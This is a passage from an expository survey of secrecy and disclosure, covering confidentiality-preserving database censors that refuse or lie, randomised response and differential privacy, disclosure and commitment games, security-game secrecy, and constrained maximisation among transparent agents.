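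Biskup (2016), in *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, describes a patient, Lisa, who has a broken arm and a broken leg. The asker knows that a broken arm means a low workload and a broken leg means high costs. The holder must keep the asker from learning that Lisa has both a low workload and high costs. If the asker first asks whether her arm is broken, the holder says yes, since a low workload alone is not a secret. If the asker then asks about the leg, a "yes" would reveal the secret, so the holder refuses to answer, and would refuse even if the leg were not broken. If the asker had started with the leg, the holder would have confirmed the broken leg and refused to answer about the arm.

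### What the proofs guarantee

Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, define confidentiality as follows. For every database, list of potential secrets, secret on that list and sequence of questions, there must be another database that would have produced the same answers but in which the secret isn't true. The asker then can't tell which of the two databases they are questioning.

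In Lisa's case, the other database could describe a patient with a broken arm, a low workload, a healthy leg and ordinary costs. The censor would still have answered "yes" about the arm and refused to answer about the leg. The general proof applies the same reasoning to one question at a time. Since the log never implies the secret, some database fits the log and lacks the secret. The censor uses only the log and the list of secrets to decide whether to refuse, and these are the same for both databases, so it refuses for both or for neither. If it answers, the answer goes into the log, and the proof continues with a database that fits the longer log.

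The holder must make the added refusals to get this guarantee. Biskup and Weibert cite earlier work showing that censors must be more restrictive when askers know the list of secrets. An asker who doesn't know the list can't tell which row a question belongs to, so they learn less from a refusal. But askers can often guess what is on a secret list. For example, they can suspect that a hospital's list includes cancer without seeing its policy.

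The guarantee also requires an accurate log of what the asker knows. A colleague who has seen Lisa limping knows more than the censor assumes, so an answer that looks safe may reveal the secret to them. In an example from Shmatikov, the asker learns that *x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1. If the four unknowns can be any numbers, there are many solutions. If the asker also knows that each is 0 or 1, the only solution is that *x* and *y* are 0 and *w* and *z* are 1.

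### When the holder may not know the answer

Real databases have gaps, so a third honest reply is "I don't know". A question now has three possible values: the records imply yes, they imply no, or they imply neither. Biskup and Weibert use this table:

| Answers that would reveal a secret | Records imply yes | Records imply no | Records imply neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" and "no" | refuse | refuse | refuse (added) |
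| Only "yes" | refuse | "no" | refuse (added) |
| Only "no" | "yes" | refuse | refuse (added) |
| Neither | "yes" | "no" | "don't know" |

Four of the refusals withhold a true answer that would reveal a secret. The other three prevent meta-inferences, and Biskup and Weibert proved that no table of this kind can work with fewer. In the rows where only one answer is dangerous, a second refusal is needed because, as before, a lone refusal would identify the true value.

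The top row needs a third refusal because, with only two, a refusal would tell the asker that the records settle the question, and the asker can sometimes work out the answer from that. Suppose the asker already knows that a patient has cancer or AIDS, both of which are potential secrets. They ask whether she has influenza, and the holder says the records don't settle it. They ask whether she has cancer or influenza, and the holder says yes. Finally they ask whether she has cancer, and the holder refuses. If the records ruled out cancer, they would imply influenza, and the holder would have said so when first asked. So the records must show that she has cancer. If the holder also refuses in the third column, a refusal no longer shows that the records settle the question, and the asker can't draw this inference.

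Biskup and Weibert (2005) avoid some of these refusals with a later censor that also tracks partial conclusions, such as "the records settle this question", and checks whether each one would be harmful. If knowing that the records settle the question would do no harm, the holder can say "I don't know" when that is true. So the minimum of three holds for the simpler, four-row table.

The table for incomplete databases also shows how weak the definition of confidentiality can be. When only "yes" is dangerous, the holder answers "no" for everyone whose records rule out the secret, and refuses only for those whose records confirm it or have a gap. Suppose the records show cancer for 1% of patients, rule it out for 97% and are silent on 2%. The holder refuses for 3% of patients, and a third of them have cancer on record. Each refusal still meets the definition, because it could be due to a gap,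 but it raises the asker's estimate of the chance that the records show cancer from 1% to 33%, which an employer choosing between applicants may treat as proof.

Pappachan's *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* adopts a stricter standard, full deniability, under which the answers must not let an asker infer anything about the sensitive data. It criticises earlier methods that prevent only the exact reconstruction of a secret.

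### Lying instead of refusing

A holder who lies can answer "no" whenever "yes" would reveal a secret. This is pooling, as when Yudkowsky says he stayed home the night he hid a fugitive.

But a holder who only lies can end up with no safe answer. Suppose cancer and AIDS are both potential secrets, and the holder has truthfully said that the patient has one or the other. If the asker then asks about cancer, "yes" reveals cancer and "no" reveals AIDS. Biskup and Weibert call this a "hopeless situation". To avoid it, the holder has to lie earlier and deny that the patient has either disease. In general, a holder who only lies must prevent the asker from learning even that *at least one* of the secrets is true. A holder who refuses can admit that the patient has one of the two diseases and then refuse to say which.

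Combining the methods removes the need for the earlier lie. The holder tells the truth if it would reveal no secret, lies if the truth would reveal a secret but the lie wouldn't, and refuses if both would. Biskup states that all three methods satisfy the definition of confidentiality for every sequence of questions, and sets out their rules:

| Method | When the holder withholds the true answer | What the holder does instead |
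|---|---|---|
| Refusing | either possible answer would reveal a secret | refuses |
| Lying | the true answer would reveal that at least one secret is true | gives the opposite answer |
| Combining | the true answer would reveal a secret | lies if that is safe, and otherwise refuses |

The combined method never withholds a harmless answer, which makes it look the most helpful, but much of this help disappears if the asker knows the rule. Suppose only "yes" to a question would reveal a secret. The refusing holder always refuses to answer, and the combining holder always says "no". The "no" is often true, but an asker who knows the rule can't tell when, so they learn as much from it as from a refusal. Biskup points out more generally that what an asker learns depends on the details of the censor, not only on the words of the answer.

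If the holder sometimes lies, an asker who doesn't know the rule will believe every "no" and sometimes be wrong. Biskup and Weibert prefer refusal where people act on the answers, as when doctors and nurses choose medication, because every answer the holder does give is true. But when the holder refuses, the asker immediately notices that something is being withheld. Lying hides this from askers who don't know the rule, who are also the people it harms.

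In *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying*, Biskup (2000) found that when the asker doesn't know the list of secrets, refusal can also protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. The result applies to *secrecies*, where the holder must hide whether a statement is true or false, rather than hide it only when it is true. It does not cover the consequences if the asker leaves angrily or searches the house, because the model covers only what the asker can deduce.

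### Randomised response

A refusing holder tells the asker nothing about a dangerous question, but sometimes the holder would like to tell them a little. A person answering a survey about drug use may want researchers to know how common it is but not who uses drugs. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response* for such surveys. Textbooks often give a version that uses two fair coins.

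The respondent tosses a coin where the interviewer can't see it. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss another coin and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone with the trait says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Someone without it says "yes" only when the coins tell them to, with probability 1/4. If π is the share of people with the trait and λ is the share who say "yes", then

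λ = (3/4)π + (1/4)(1 − π) = 1/4 + π/2

so the researchers can estimate π as 2λ − 1/2. If 300 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate is 0.6 − 0.5, or 10%.

The interviewer can print this rule on the questionnaire without weakening the protection it gives respondents, as long as the coin flips stay hidden. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone with the trait as from someone without it, so it triples the odds that the respondent has the trait. If the interviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a respondent uses drugs, a "yes" raises this to 25% and a "no" lowers it to about 3.6%.

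The coins make the estimate less precise. With *n* respondents, its variance is 4λ(1 − λ)/*n*. When the true rate is 10%, λ is 0.3 and the variance is 0.84/*n*. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9/*n* = 0.09/*n*. The randomised survey therefore needs about nine times as many respondents for the same precision.

The comparison changes if people lie when asked directly. If half of those with the trait deny it, the direct survey will put the rate at about 5%, however many people it includes. Randomised response still gives 10% on average, and with more than about 320 respondents it has the smaller average squared error. This assumes that everyone follows the coins. Respondents who have never touched drugs may dislike saying "yes" just because a coin landed heads, and if they say "no" instead, the estimate will be too low.

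### Differential privacy

In 2006 Nissim and three other computer scientists introduced *differential privacy*, which turns this kind of protection into a general standard. Let *M* be a randomised method of answering questions, and let *x* and *x*′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

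P[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

When ε is small, the output is almost equally likely whichever record that person has. An asker who already knows everyone else's records can therefore change the odds about this person by a factor of at most e^ε. Randomised response with two coins has a factor of 3, so its ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Differential privacy fills two of the gaps in controlled query evaluation. It limits how much a person's own record can raise the asker's suspicion of them, whereas a censor may guarantee only that some innocent explanation remains. This limit holds whatever the asker knew beforehand, so the holder doesn't need to log what the asker knows. But it doesn't cover what the asker can infer without that person's record. If a survey shows that most people in a small town have a disease, an asker will become more suspicious of everyone there, including people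 who never took part.

If people trust the holder with their true records, the holder can add the randomness to the final answer instead. To answer "How many patients have cancer?", a hospital can count them and add random noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero. One person's record changes the count by at most 1, so noise with scale 1/ε is enough. With ε at 1.1, the typical error is about 1.3 patients. If 10,000 patients each tossed coins for the same level of protection, the coins alone would cause a typical error of about 87 patients. The smaller error gives bodies that already hold true records, such as the United States Census Bureau, a reason to add noise to published statistics instead of to each person's answers.

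Repeating a question weakens the protection. If someone answers the same survey question five times with new coin tosses and says "yes" each time, the odds that they have the trait increase by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, which raises a 1% probability to 71%. After 20 rounds, a person with the trait will have said "yes" about 15 times and a person without it about 5 times, so the interviewer is unlikely to confuse them. The respondent can prevent this by tossing the coins once and repeating the same answer. That doesn't help if the interviewer asks different questions about the same secret, such as whether they used drugs this month and then whether they used any this year.

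Answering *k* questions at ε each gives a total ε of at most *k*ε. The holder can set a limit on the total, called a *privacy budget*, and divide it among the questions. If the hospital spreads a budget of 1.1 over 100 counts, each gets an ε of 0.011, and the typical error rises from about 1.3 patients to about 129. More careful accounting can reduce the error, especially if the holder accepts a tiny chance of a larger leak, but still doesn't let the holder answer an unlimited number of questions accurately.

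When the budget runs out, the holder has to stop answering. If the holder fixed the budget and each question's share of it in advance, this refusal is safe for the reason Kenthapadi and colleagues gave. The asker could have predicted it by counting the questions.

These guarantees apply to the rule as written, but programmers often make mistakes when implementing it in software. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) warn in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* that subtle bugs in differential privacy software frequently invalidate the proofs. Publishing the program lets outsiders look for such bugs. This doesn't weaken the protection if the program is correct, but it may if an asker finds a bug before the holder does and uses it to get at the data.

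## Game models: what silence reveals, and when announcing the rule pays

A database program follows its rule even when its owner would gain from an exception, but people can abandon a rule once they know the facts, and someone with good news often wants to. Economists have worked out what an asker can infer from silence when everyone who holds information does what suits them at the time.

### How silence unravels

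Suppose someone is selling a used car whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Only the seller knows the quality. The seller can show an inspection certificate or say nothing, but can't fake a certificate. The buyer pays a price equal to the average quality he expects, given what the seller did.

If no seller ever showed a certificate, the buyer would pay 3. A seller with a 5 has the most to gain from showing it. Once the buyer realises that sellers with a 5 always show their certificates, he knows that a silent seller has a 4 at best and pays only 2.5. Sellers with a 4 then do better by showing theirs, which lowers the price for a silent seller to 2. Sellers with a 3 show theirs next, and the price falls to 1.5. Then sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, so the buyer can infer exactly what a silent seller has.

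Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process *unraveling*. Everyone whose news is better than the silent group's average wants to disclose it, and each disclosure makes silence look worse for those who remain. This explains why a press office would deny false stories even though doing so gives away the true ones.

Sellers as a group gain nothing from full disclosure. They receive 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, which averages 3, and each would have received 3 if nobody had a certificate. A seller who didn't yet know their car's quality would have no reason to prefer either arrangement, unless they disliked risk.

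The argument holds only if the buyer draws the inference, disclosure is free, and the buyer is sure that the seller has a certificate to show. A naive buyer would keep paying 3 to silent sellers, so sellers with a 1 or a 2 could stay silent and be overpaid.

### When silence survives

Robert Verrecchia (1983) dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. A company that reveals its profits to investors, for instance, also reveals them to its competitors. Suppose showing the certificate costs the seller 1.2. A seller with a 5 keeps 3.8 and a seller with a 4 keeps 2.8, so both still show it. The buyer then pays a silent seller 2, the average of the remaining values. A seller with a 3 would keep only 1.8 by showing the certificate, so the unraveling stops there, and the buyer doesn't learn whether a silent seller's car is a 1, a 2 or a 3.

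Ronald Dye (1985) dropped the other assumption. Suppose 50 of 100 sellers have no certificate and can't prove that they have none. Their cars average 3. The other 50 have certificates, ten at each level from 1 to 5. If the sellers with a certified 1 or 2 keep quiet, the 70 silent sellers' cars average about 2.57. Buyers will pay that much for a silent seller's car, so sellers with a 1 or 2 get more by hiding their certificates, and sellers with a 3 or higher get more by showing them. If only ten sellers in 100 lack a certificate, the price of a silent seller's car drops to about 1.71, and only sellers with a 1 still hide their certificates.

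In Dye's model, sellers who withhold information can hide among others who would have answered if they could. The same was true of the patients whose records had gaps. In both cases, the cover is weaker when fewer people really have nothing to say.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat all of these as cases of one model. The holder privately knows both a value *x* and the cost *c* of disclosing it. If *P* is what the asker pays for silence, the holder discloses when *x* − *c* is at least *P*, and the asker pays

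*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*)

which is the average value among the holders who would stay silent at that price. If *c* is always zero, silence unravels completely. If it is the same positive number for everybody, the result is Verrecchia's. If it is zero for some holders and infinite for others, the result is Dye's, because having no evidence has the same effect as having evidence that would cost an infinite amount to show.

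The equation can have more than one solution. In the example with a cost of 1.2, suppose the buyer is more suspicious and pays only 1.5 for silence. A seller with a 3 then prefers to speak and keep 1.8. Only sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent, which makes 1.5 the right price. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the less suspicious outcome is more plausible. Sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 would all gain if the buyer took silence to mean "3 or less", and nobody else would, so the buyer has good reason to take it that way.

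They also show that a cost of disclosure doesn't always preserve some silence, contrary to a common belief. Suppose values follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero, in which extremely bad values are fairly common. For any cut-off below zero, the holder at the cut-off is exactly 1 better than the average of everyone below it. If disclosing costs 0.8, the best holder in any silent group gains by disclosing, however bad the news, so the group shrinks until no one is silent. With a bell curve, holders far down the tail could be mistaken for few people much worse than themselves, so the gain from disclosing eventually falls below the cost and some holders stay silent.

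Verrecchia's and Dye's models both imply that firms never disclose news below some cut-off. Real firms announce bad news quite often, which makes sense if the cost of disclosure varies. Using 19,060 firm-years of data on managers' earnings forecasts, Bertomeu and colleagues estimate that this cost averages 1.77 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of about 4. That would make the cost negative roughly a third of the time, meaning that the manager has some other reason to publish, such as fear of a lawsuit over keeping quiet.

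In these estimates, the average news behind a silence is only 0.11 standard deviations below expectations, so an investor who understood the firms' behaviour would mark a silent firm down very little. But this figure comes from assuming that managers and investors reason correctly, so it doesn't test whether investors do. The estimates also assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the data fit a range of costs.

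### Promising to stay silent

All of these sellers decide what to do after learning what they have. Suppose instead that a seller commits, before any inspection, never to show a certificate, and the buyer knows this. The buyer then learns nothing from silence and pays 3 every time. Without the commitment, and with a disclosure cost of 1.2, the seller would receive 2, 2, 2, 2.8 or 3.8, depending on the car, which averages 2.52. Committing therefore gains the seller 0.48 on average, the amount saved on certificates.

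The seller gains this only if the buyer knows the rule. A buyer who hasn't heard of it will assume that the silent seller has a 3 at best, and pay 2. The rule also has to be binding, because a seller who turns out to have a 5 would rather break it and keep 3.8. So a seller who plans to stay silent does better by announcing the rule to everyone in advance, in a way they can check.

A game from Conitzer and Sandholm's *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006) shows how much a player can gain by announcing a rule. The row player, "she", chooses top or bottom, and the column player, "he", chooses left or right. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

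| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, top gives her one more point than bottom whatever he does. He can see this, so he expects top and chooses left, and she gets 2. If she visibly commits to bottom, he chooses right and she gets 3.

She can do better still by committing to choose between top and bottom by tossing a fair coin. Left and right then each give him an average of 0.5. If he chooses right, she gets 4 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 3.5.

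He has no particular reason to break the tie in her favour, but she can give him one by choosing bottom 51% of the time. This makes right slightly better for him and still gives her 3.49. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) cites this kind of tiny adjustment as the usual justification for assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

He must know the odds but not see the coin, just as with the hundred-sided die. If he sees the coin land before he moves, he answers top with left and bottom with right. She then gets 2 or 3, for an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 she would get by committing to bottom. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses the same game with her payoffs one point lower, and points out that committing to a mixture differs from randomly choosing what to commit to.

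Just telling him the plan doesn't work either, because he knows that whatever he does, she would gain a point by playing top instead. But if he happens to play right without knowing her rule, she can secretly play top and get 4, which is more than any announcement could give her.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, studied two-player games in which one player, the leader, can commit to any mixture of her actions. They proved that her equilibrium payoffs as leader, taken as a set, are at least as high as her equilibrium payoffs when both players move simultaneously. The reasoning is short if the follower breaks ties in her favor. Suppose she announces the mixture she was already playing in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. His old reply is still one of his best replies, and he will switch only to one that is at least as good for her. So she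 can't lose by announcing that mixture, and she may gain by announcing a different one.

They found the same for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player what to do. The result requires that the follower sees the commitment and responds in his own best interest, and most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. It also doesn't cover a follower who makes mistakes. It compares commitment only with equilibrium play, so a leader who can count on the follower to choose right by mistake may still do better by keeping the strategy secret.

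In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player gains nothing by committing to a strategy. Conitzer notes that the best mixture for her to commit to is the same as the equilibrium mixture, which guarantees her the most she can get against an opponent who always finds the worst reply for her. If a holder hides a letter in one of two drawers with equal probability and a thief has time to open only one, the thief has a 50% chance of finding it whether or not he knows the probabilities.

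### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example of a holder who gains by publishing a rule for withholding some information. A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The judge acquits everyone if there is no evidence, and convicts the 30 guilty defendants if a test always reveals the truth.

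The prosecutor can choose what test to run, but must report whatever it finds. Suppose she picks one that clears 40 of the 70 innocent defendants and gives no result for the other 60 people. Those 60 include all 30 guilty defendants, so each has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts them all. This doubles convictions from 30 to 60. The judge knows how the test works and that half of those convicted are innocent, but still can't do better by ignoring the test.

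The arithmetic is the same as for the holder with private evenings, who mixed in enough innocent days to keep suspicion too low for an asker to act on. The prosecutor needs suspicion to stay at or above 50%, so she can include at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of people in the silent group.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method starts from *V*(μ), the holder's payoff when the asker believes with probability μ that the defendant is guilty. Any public test splits the starting belief into several later beliefs that average back to it. The highest payoff the holder can reach is therefore the height, at the starting belief, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above *V*. For the prosecutor, *V* is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, so its height at the starting belief of 0.3 is 0.6.

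The car seller's payoff has no such jump. The price rises steadily with the quality the buyer expects, so *V* is a straight line and no disclosure rule changes the seller's average payoff. Sellers gained from promising silence only because certificates cost money.

The prosecutor's gain depends on the judge trusting the published description of the test. If the prosecutor could run the test repeatedly, or hide results that cleared people, a report of "nothing found either way" would no longer mean 50%. If the judge believed any accusation, the prosecutor could do better with a secret rule of accusing everybody, which would produce 100 convictions.

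### Secret facts under a known rule

Police forces often keep patrols secret, and economists and computer scientists have built several models in which secrecy is the right choice. In most of these models, the police hide a fact or the result of a random draw, and the rule itself could be public.

Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, describe a small police station with three districts, A, B and C. The station has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker who hits an unguarded district gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If the district is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything.

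First suppose the police reveal how many units they have and the probability that each district is guarded. With one unit, they guard A half the time and B half the time, and lose 6 on average. With two, they guard A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. Attacking any district then gains the attacker 1.5 on average, so the police lose 1.5 on average.

Suppose that on days with two units, one always works in plain clothes. The attacker sees one unit every day and can't tell which kind of day it is. On weak days the police guard A and B half the time each, and on strong days they guard both. An attack on A or B is worth 6 on a weak day and nothing on a strong one, which averages 3. That still beats the 2 he could get from C, so he attacks A or B. The police lose nothing on strong days, so their average loss falls from 3.75 to 3.

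In this equilibrium, the attacker can work out that the police always disguise the second unit, but this doesn't help him. Even if the police published the whole plan, he could expect at most 3. The plan works by making strong days look like weak ones, and the police need to hide only the number of units on duty that day.

Visible patrols become the better choice if the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in C. With two visible units and the same odds as before, the attacker is again indifferent between the three districts, and the police would like him to choose C. If he does, they expect (1/4) × 8 − (3/4) × 2 = 0.5, more than the 0 they get from disguise. He has to see the patrols for the police to steer him there.

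Guo and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, the police do at least as well using disguise as revealing everything, for any number of units. When the number of units varies so little that the police would guard the same districts every day, disguise has an equilibrium in which they do no better than by revealing everything, and may do much worse. In the researchers' experiments, secrecy was better mainly in games that were close to zero-sum. The researchers think many real security problems are close to zero-sum, which would justify plainclothes police.

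Edward Lazear derived a different condition in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), a paper on whether police should announce where they patrol. Suppose 10 patrol cars each cover one mile of a 100-mile road, and speeding is worth $10 a mile to drivers. If the fine is $200 and the cars are in random, secret places, a driver expects to pay $20 for each mile of speeding, so nobody speeds. Announcing the locations would free drivers to speed on the 90 unpatrolled miles.

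If the fine is only $50, the expected fine under secrecy is $5 a mile and everybody speeds everywhere. The police should then announce where the cars are, because at least nobody will speed on those 10 miles. Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams. If students find learning easy enough, an unpredictable exam makes them study the whole syllabus. If they find it very hard, they may give up, and it is better to tell them what the exam will cover so that they learn that part.

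Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker with two tasks who knows which one he finds easier. His employer wants him to balance them but doesn't know which is easier for him. If she publishes how much she will pay for each, he concentrates on the easier task. They call this gaming. One of their examples is the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools, which used published weights. Some schools cut their full-time intake to raise its median test score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

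Their employer instead announces that she will toss a coin after the worker has finished to decide which task earns the higher rate. A worker who dislikes risk will put effort into both tasks, in case the one he prefers earns the lower rate. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test.

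But the lottery makes the worker bear risk, and the employer has to pay him for it. Ederer and colleagues show that some published scheme beats the lottery if the worker has no private knowledge about which task is easier, if he hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't much need him to balance his effort across tasks. The lottery does better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, because then a little uncertainty is enough to even out his effort. They consider only pay that rises in a straight line with measured performance, so a more complicated published scheme might do as well.

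The employer here can publish everything except the result of the coin toss, just as the police can publish everything except where their cars are this morning. These are good arguments for secrecy, but not for an exploitable policy.

### Hiding the rule itself

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) showed in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that a bank can end up worse off by hiding how it scores loan applications than by publishing the formula. The usual argument for secrecy is that applicants who knew the formula would manipulate it, but applicants who don't know it will still try, using whatever they have heard from friends, and these attempts can leave the bank worse off.

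Suppose that people with a natural score of 60 or more deserve a loan, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points and will do so if that gets them a loan. A bank that expects this sets the bar at 70. If it publishes the bar, everyone with a natural score of 60 or more meets it and gets a loan, and no one below 60 can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank keeps the bar secret, and applicants guess that it is 60. Those from 60 to 69 think they have already passed and do nothing, so the bank turns away all these good customers. It could lower the bar to 60, but then applicants from 50 to 59 would raise their scores to 60 and get loans they don't deserve. A secret bar of 60 works only if applicants have no idea where it is.

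Ghalme and colleagues call the bank's extra error under secrecy the *price of opacity*, and give conditions under which it is positive. Under those conditions, the bank makes fewer errors if it announces its rule, because the rule was designed for applicants who respond to it accurately, and applicants who don't know it may not.

### Weapons inspections and intercepted messages

In military models, the belief that a country is hiding something can matter as much as what it is hiding. Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2008) studied a country that refuses arms inspections so that others can't tell whether it has weapons. According to the summary of their results in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2023), this ambiguity can deter an attack but can also lead to a mistaken one. An unarmed country that refuses inspectors looks the same as an armed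 one that refuses them, which protects it only if its enemy is more inclined to avoid a country that might be armed than to strike it first.

Ma and colleagues consider a country that may be secretly building a weapon, and a stronger rival that must decide whether to strike. The rival's spies are usually right, but the country may be able to scramble their reports, making them no better than a coin toss. A country with this ability is better off than one without it. But the more the rival suspects the ability, the more readily the rival strikes, sometimes when the country isn't building a weapon. This can leave both sides worse off, even when the country never had the ability.

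The country would therefore like its rival to believe that it can't scramble anything, but the rival can't take its word for this because the country also has every reason to acquire the ability in secret. Publishing would help both sides if the country could provably give up the ability, just as the car seller would gain by provably giving up the certificate. Without proof, even a country that can't scramble anything is worse off, because its rival has to allow for the possibility that it can.

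*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a problem the British faced after they broke the German Enigma cipher. If they acted on every message they decoded, the Germans would notice and change the cipher. In the model, one player always knows the other's move in advance and chooses each round whether to act on it. The opponent thinks the first player is guessing, keeps a running estimate of how often the guesses are right, and ends the game for good once that estimate exceeds some limit.

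Suppose that her estimate starts at 1/11, as if she had already seen 1 hit in 11 tries, and that her limit is 25%. He can score two hits straight away, which raises it to 3/13, or 23%. A third would take it to 4/14, or 29%, and end the game. What he should do next depends on δ, the value to him of a hit next round compared with a hit now:

| Value of a hit one round later (δ) | Best pattern |
|---|---|
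| Below about 0.755 | three hits in a row, and the game ends |
| About 0.755 to 0.819 | two hits, two deliberate misses, two more hits, and the game ends |
| Above about 0.819 | the first two hits, two misses and a hit, then three misses before each further hit, forever |

The surprising middle pattern arises because later pauses are longer than the first. In the first pause, he needs only two misses before he can safely score again, because her estimate is still a little under the limit. Every later pause takes three misses, which isn't worth it unless he is very patient.

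Wang acknowledges that an opponent could exploit these patterns. If the opponent looked at the order of the hits as well as the total, he would notice the repeated sequence of three misses and a hit, and realise that the player wasn't guessing. The player could hide the pattern by scoring at random about a quarter of the time. But he still couldn't publish the rule, because a rule for using decoded messages would reveal that he was decoding them. For the same reason, the British couldn't announce that they sometimes ignored decoded Enigma messages, although the police could announce that they sometimes disguise a patrol.

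### When the price of transparency is negative

Let *u*(*s*, *a*) be the holder's payoff from following rule *s* when the asker responds with *a*. If the rule is secret, the asker responds to what he guesses it is, with some *a*₀. If he knows the rule, he gives his best reply to it, *a*(*s*). The price of transparency is then

*u*(*s*, *a*₀) − *u*(*s*, *a*(*s*))

If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, *a*(*s*) is the response that hurts the holder most, so the holder can't gain from the asker knowing the rule, whatever the rule is. At best it makes no difference, as with the letter in the drawer. If their interests coincide, *a*(*s*) is the response that helps the holder most, so the holder can't lose from the asker knowing it. Most relationships lie in between, and whether the holder gains or loses depends on what the asker would otherwise have guessed.

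| Rule | What the other side guesses if the rule is secret | Payoff if secret | Payoff if known | Price of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show a certificate (which costs 1.2) | the seller would show a 4 or a 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Always play top | she will play bottom | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Toss a coin between top and bottom | she will play top | 1.5 | 3.5 | −2 |
| Clear 40 innocent defendants, stay silent on the rest | silence carries no information | 0 | 60 | −60 |
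| Accuse all 100 defendants | accusations are accurate | 100 | 0 | +100 |

Secrecy helps the holder in the second and fifth rows because the other side makes a mistake that benefits her. But an asker who thinks about what the holder wants has no reason to make either mistake. He will expect her to play top, and he will doubt a prosecutor who accuses everyone. In the other three rows, the holder follows a rule that a purely self-interested person would be tempted to break, so a thoughtful asker won't expect it unless someone tells him. Publishing a rule therefore helps most when people would otherwise be least likely to believe the holder follows it.

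The threshold for the reading probability, *q*, also applies when choosing between the best secret rule and the best published one. In the two-by-two game, secretly playing top earns 4 against a man who wrongly expects bottom and 2 against one who has worked out her rule. The published coin toss earns 3.5, so it is better once *q* exceeds (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 2), or 0.25. For the prosecutor, the published test is better once the chance that the judge sees through blanket accusations exceeds (100 − 60)/(100 − 0), or 0.4.

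Both figures assume the other side believes the announcement. If he thinks she might ignore the coin and play top anyway, he will choose left, and she can then get at most 2, the same as if she had announced nothing.

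## Models of agents that can read each other's code

The other side has more reason to believe an announced rule if they can inspect whatever will carry it out, such as a computer program or a company's bylaws. The reading probability *q* is then close to 1.

### Dispositions that other people can see

Most models of this kind use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will defect, although each would get more if both cooperated.

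The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), asked which disposition serves a person best in such situations. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that is best for her. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. If people are *transparent*, everyone can see each other's disposition, so constrained maximisers get 2 when they meet each other and straightforward maximisers get 1 whoever they meet. If people are *opaque*, nobody can tell the two types apart, and straightforward maximisers do better. Gauthier thought real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than by chance but not with certainty.

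*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes an argument that straightforward maximisation is better even for transparent people, because defecting always gains a point if we take other people's behaviour as given. Gauthier rejected this argument, replying that transparent people can't take others' behaviour as given, because others decide how to treat them after seeing what they are like.

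For translucent people, the answer depends on how well they recognise each other. Let *s* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *m* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *e* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. A constrained maximiser averages 1 + *sm* − (1 − *s*)*e*, and a straightforward maximiser averages 1 + 2*se*. The constrained maximiser does better when

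*m*/*e* > 1 + 1/*s*

Constrained maximisers benefit from their disposition to cooperate only if they can reliably tell who shares it, and the rarer they are, the more reliable they must be. If they make up half the population, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are fooled. If they make up a tenth, they must do so more than eleven times as often.

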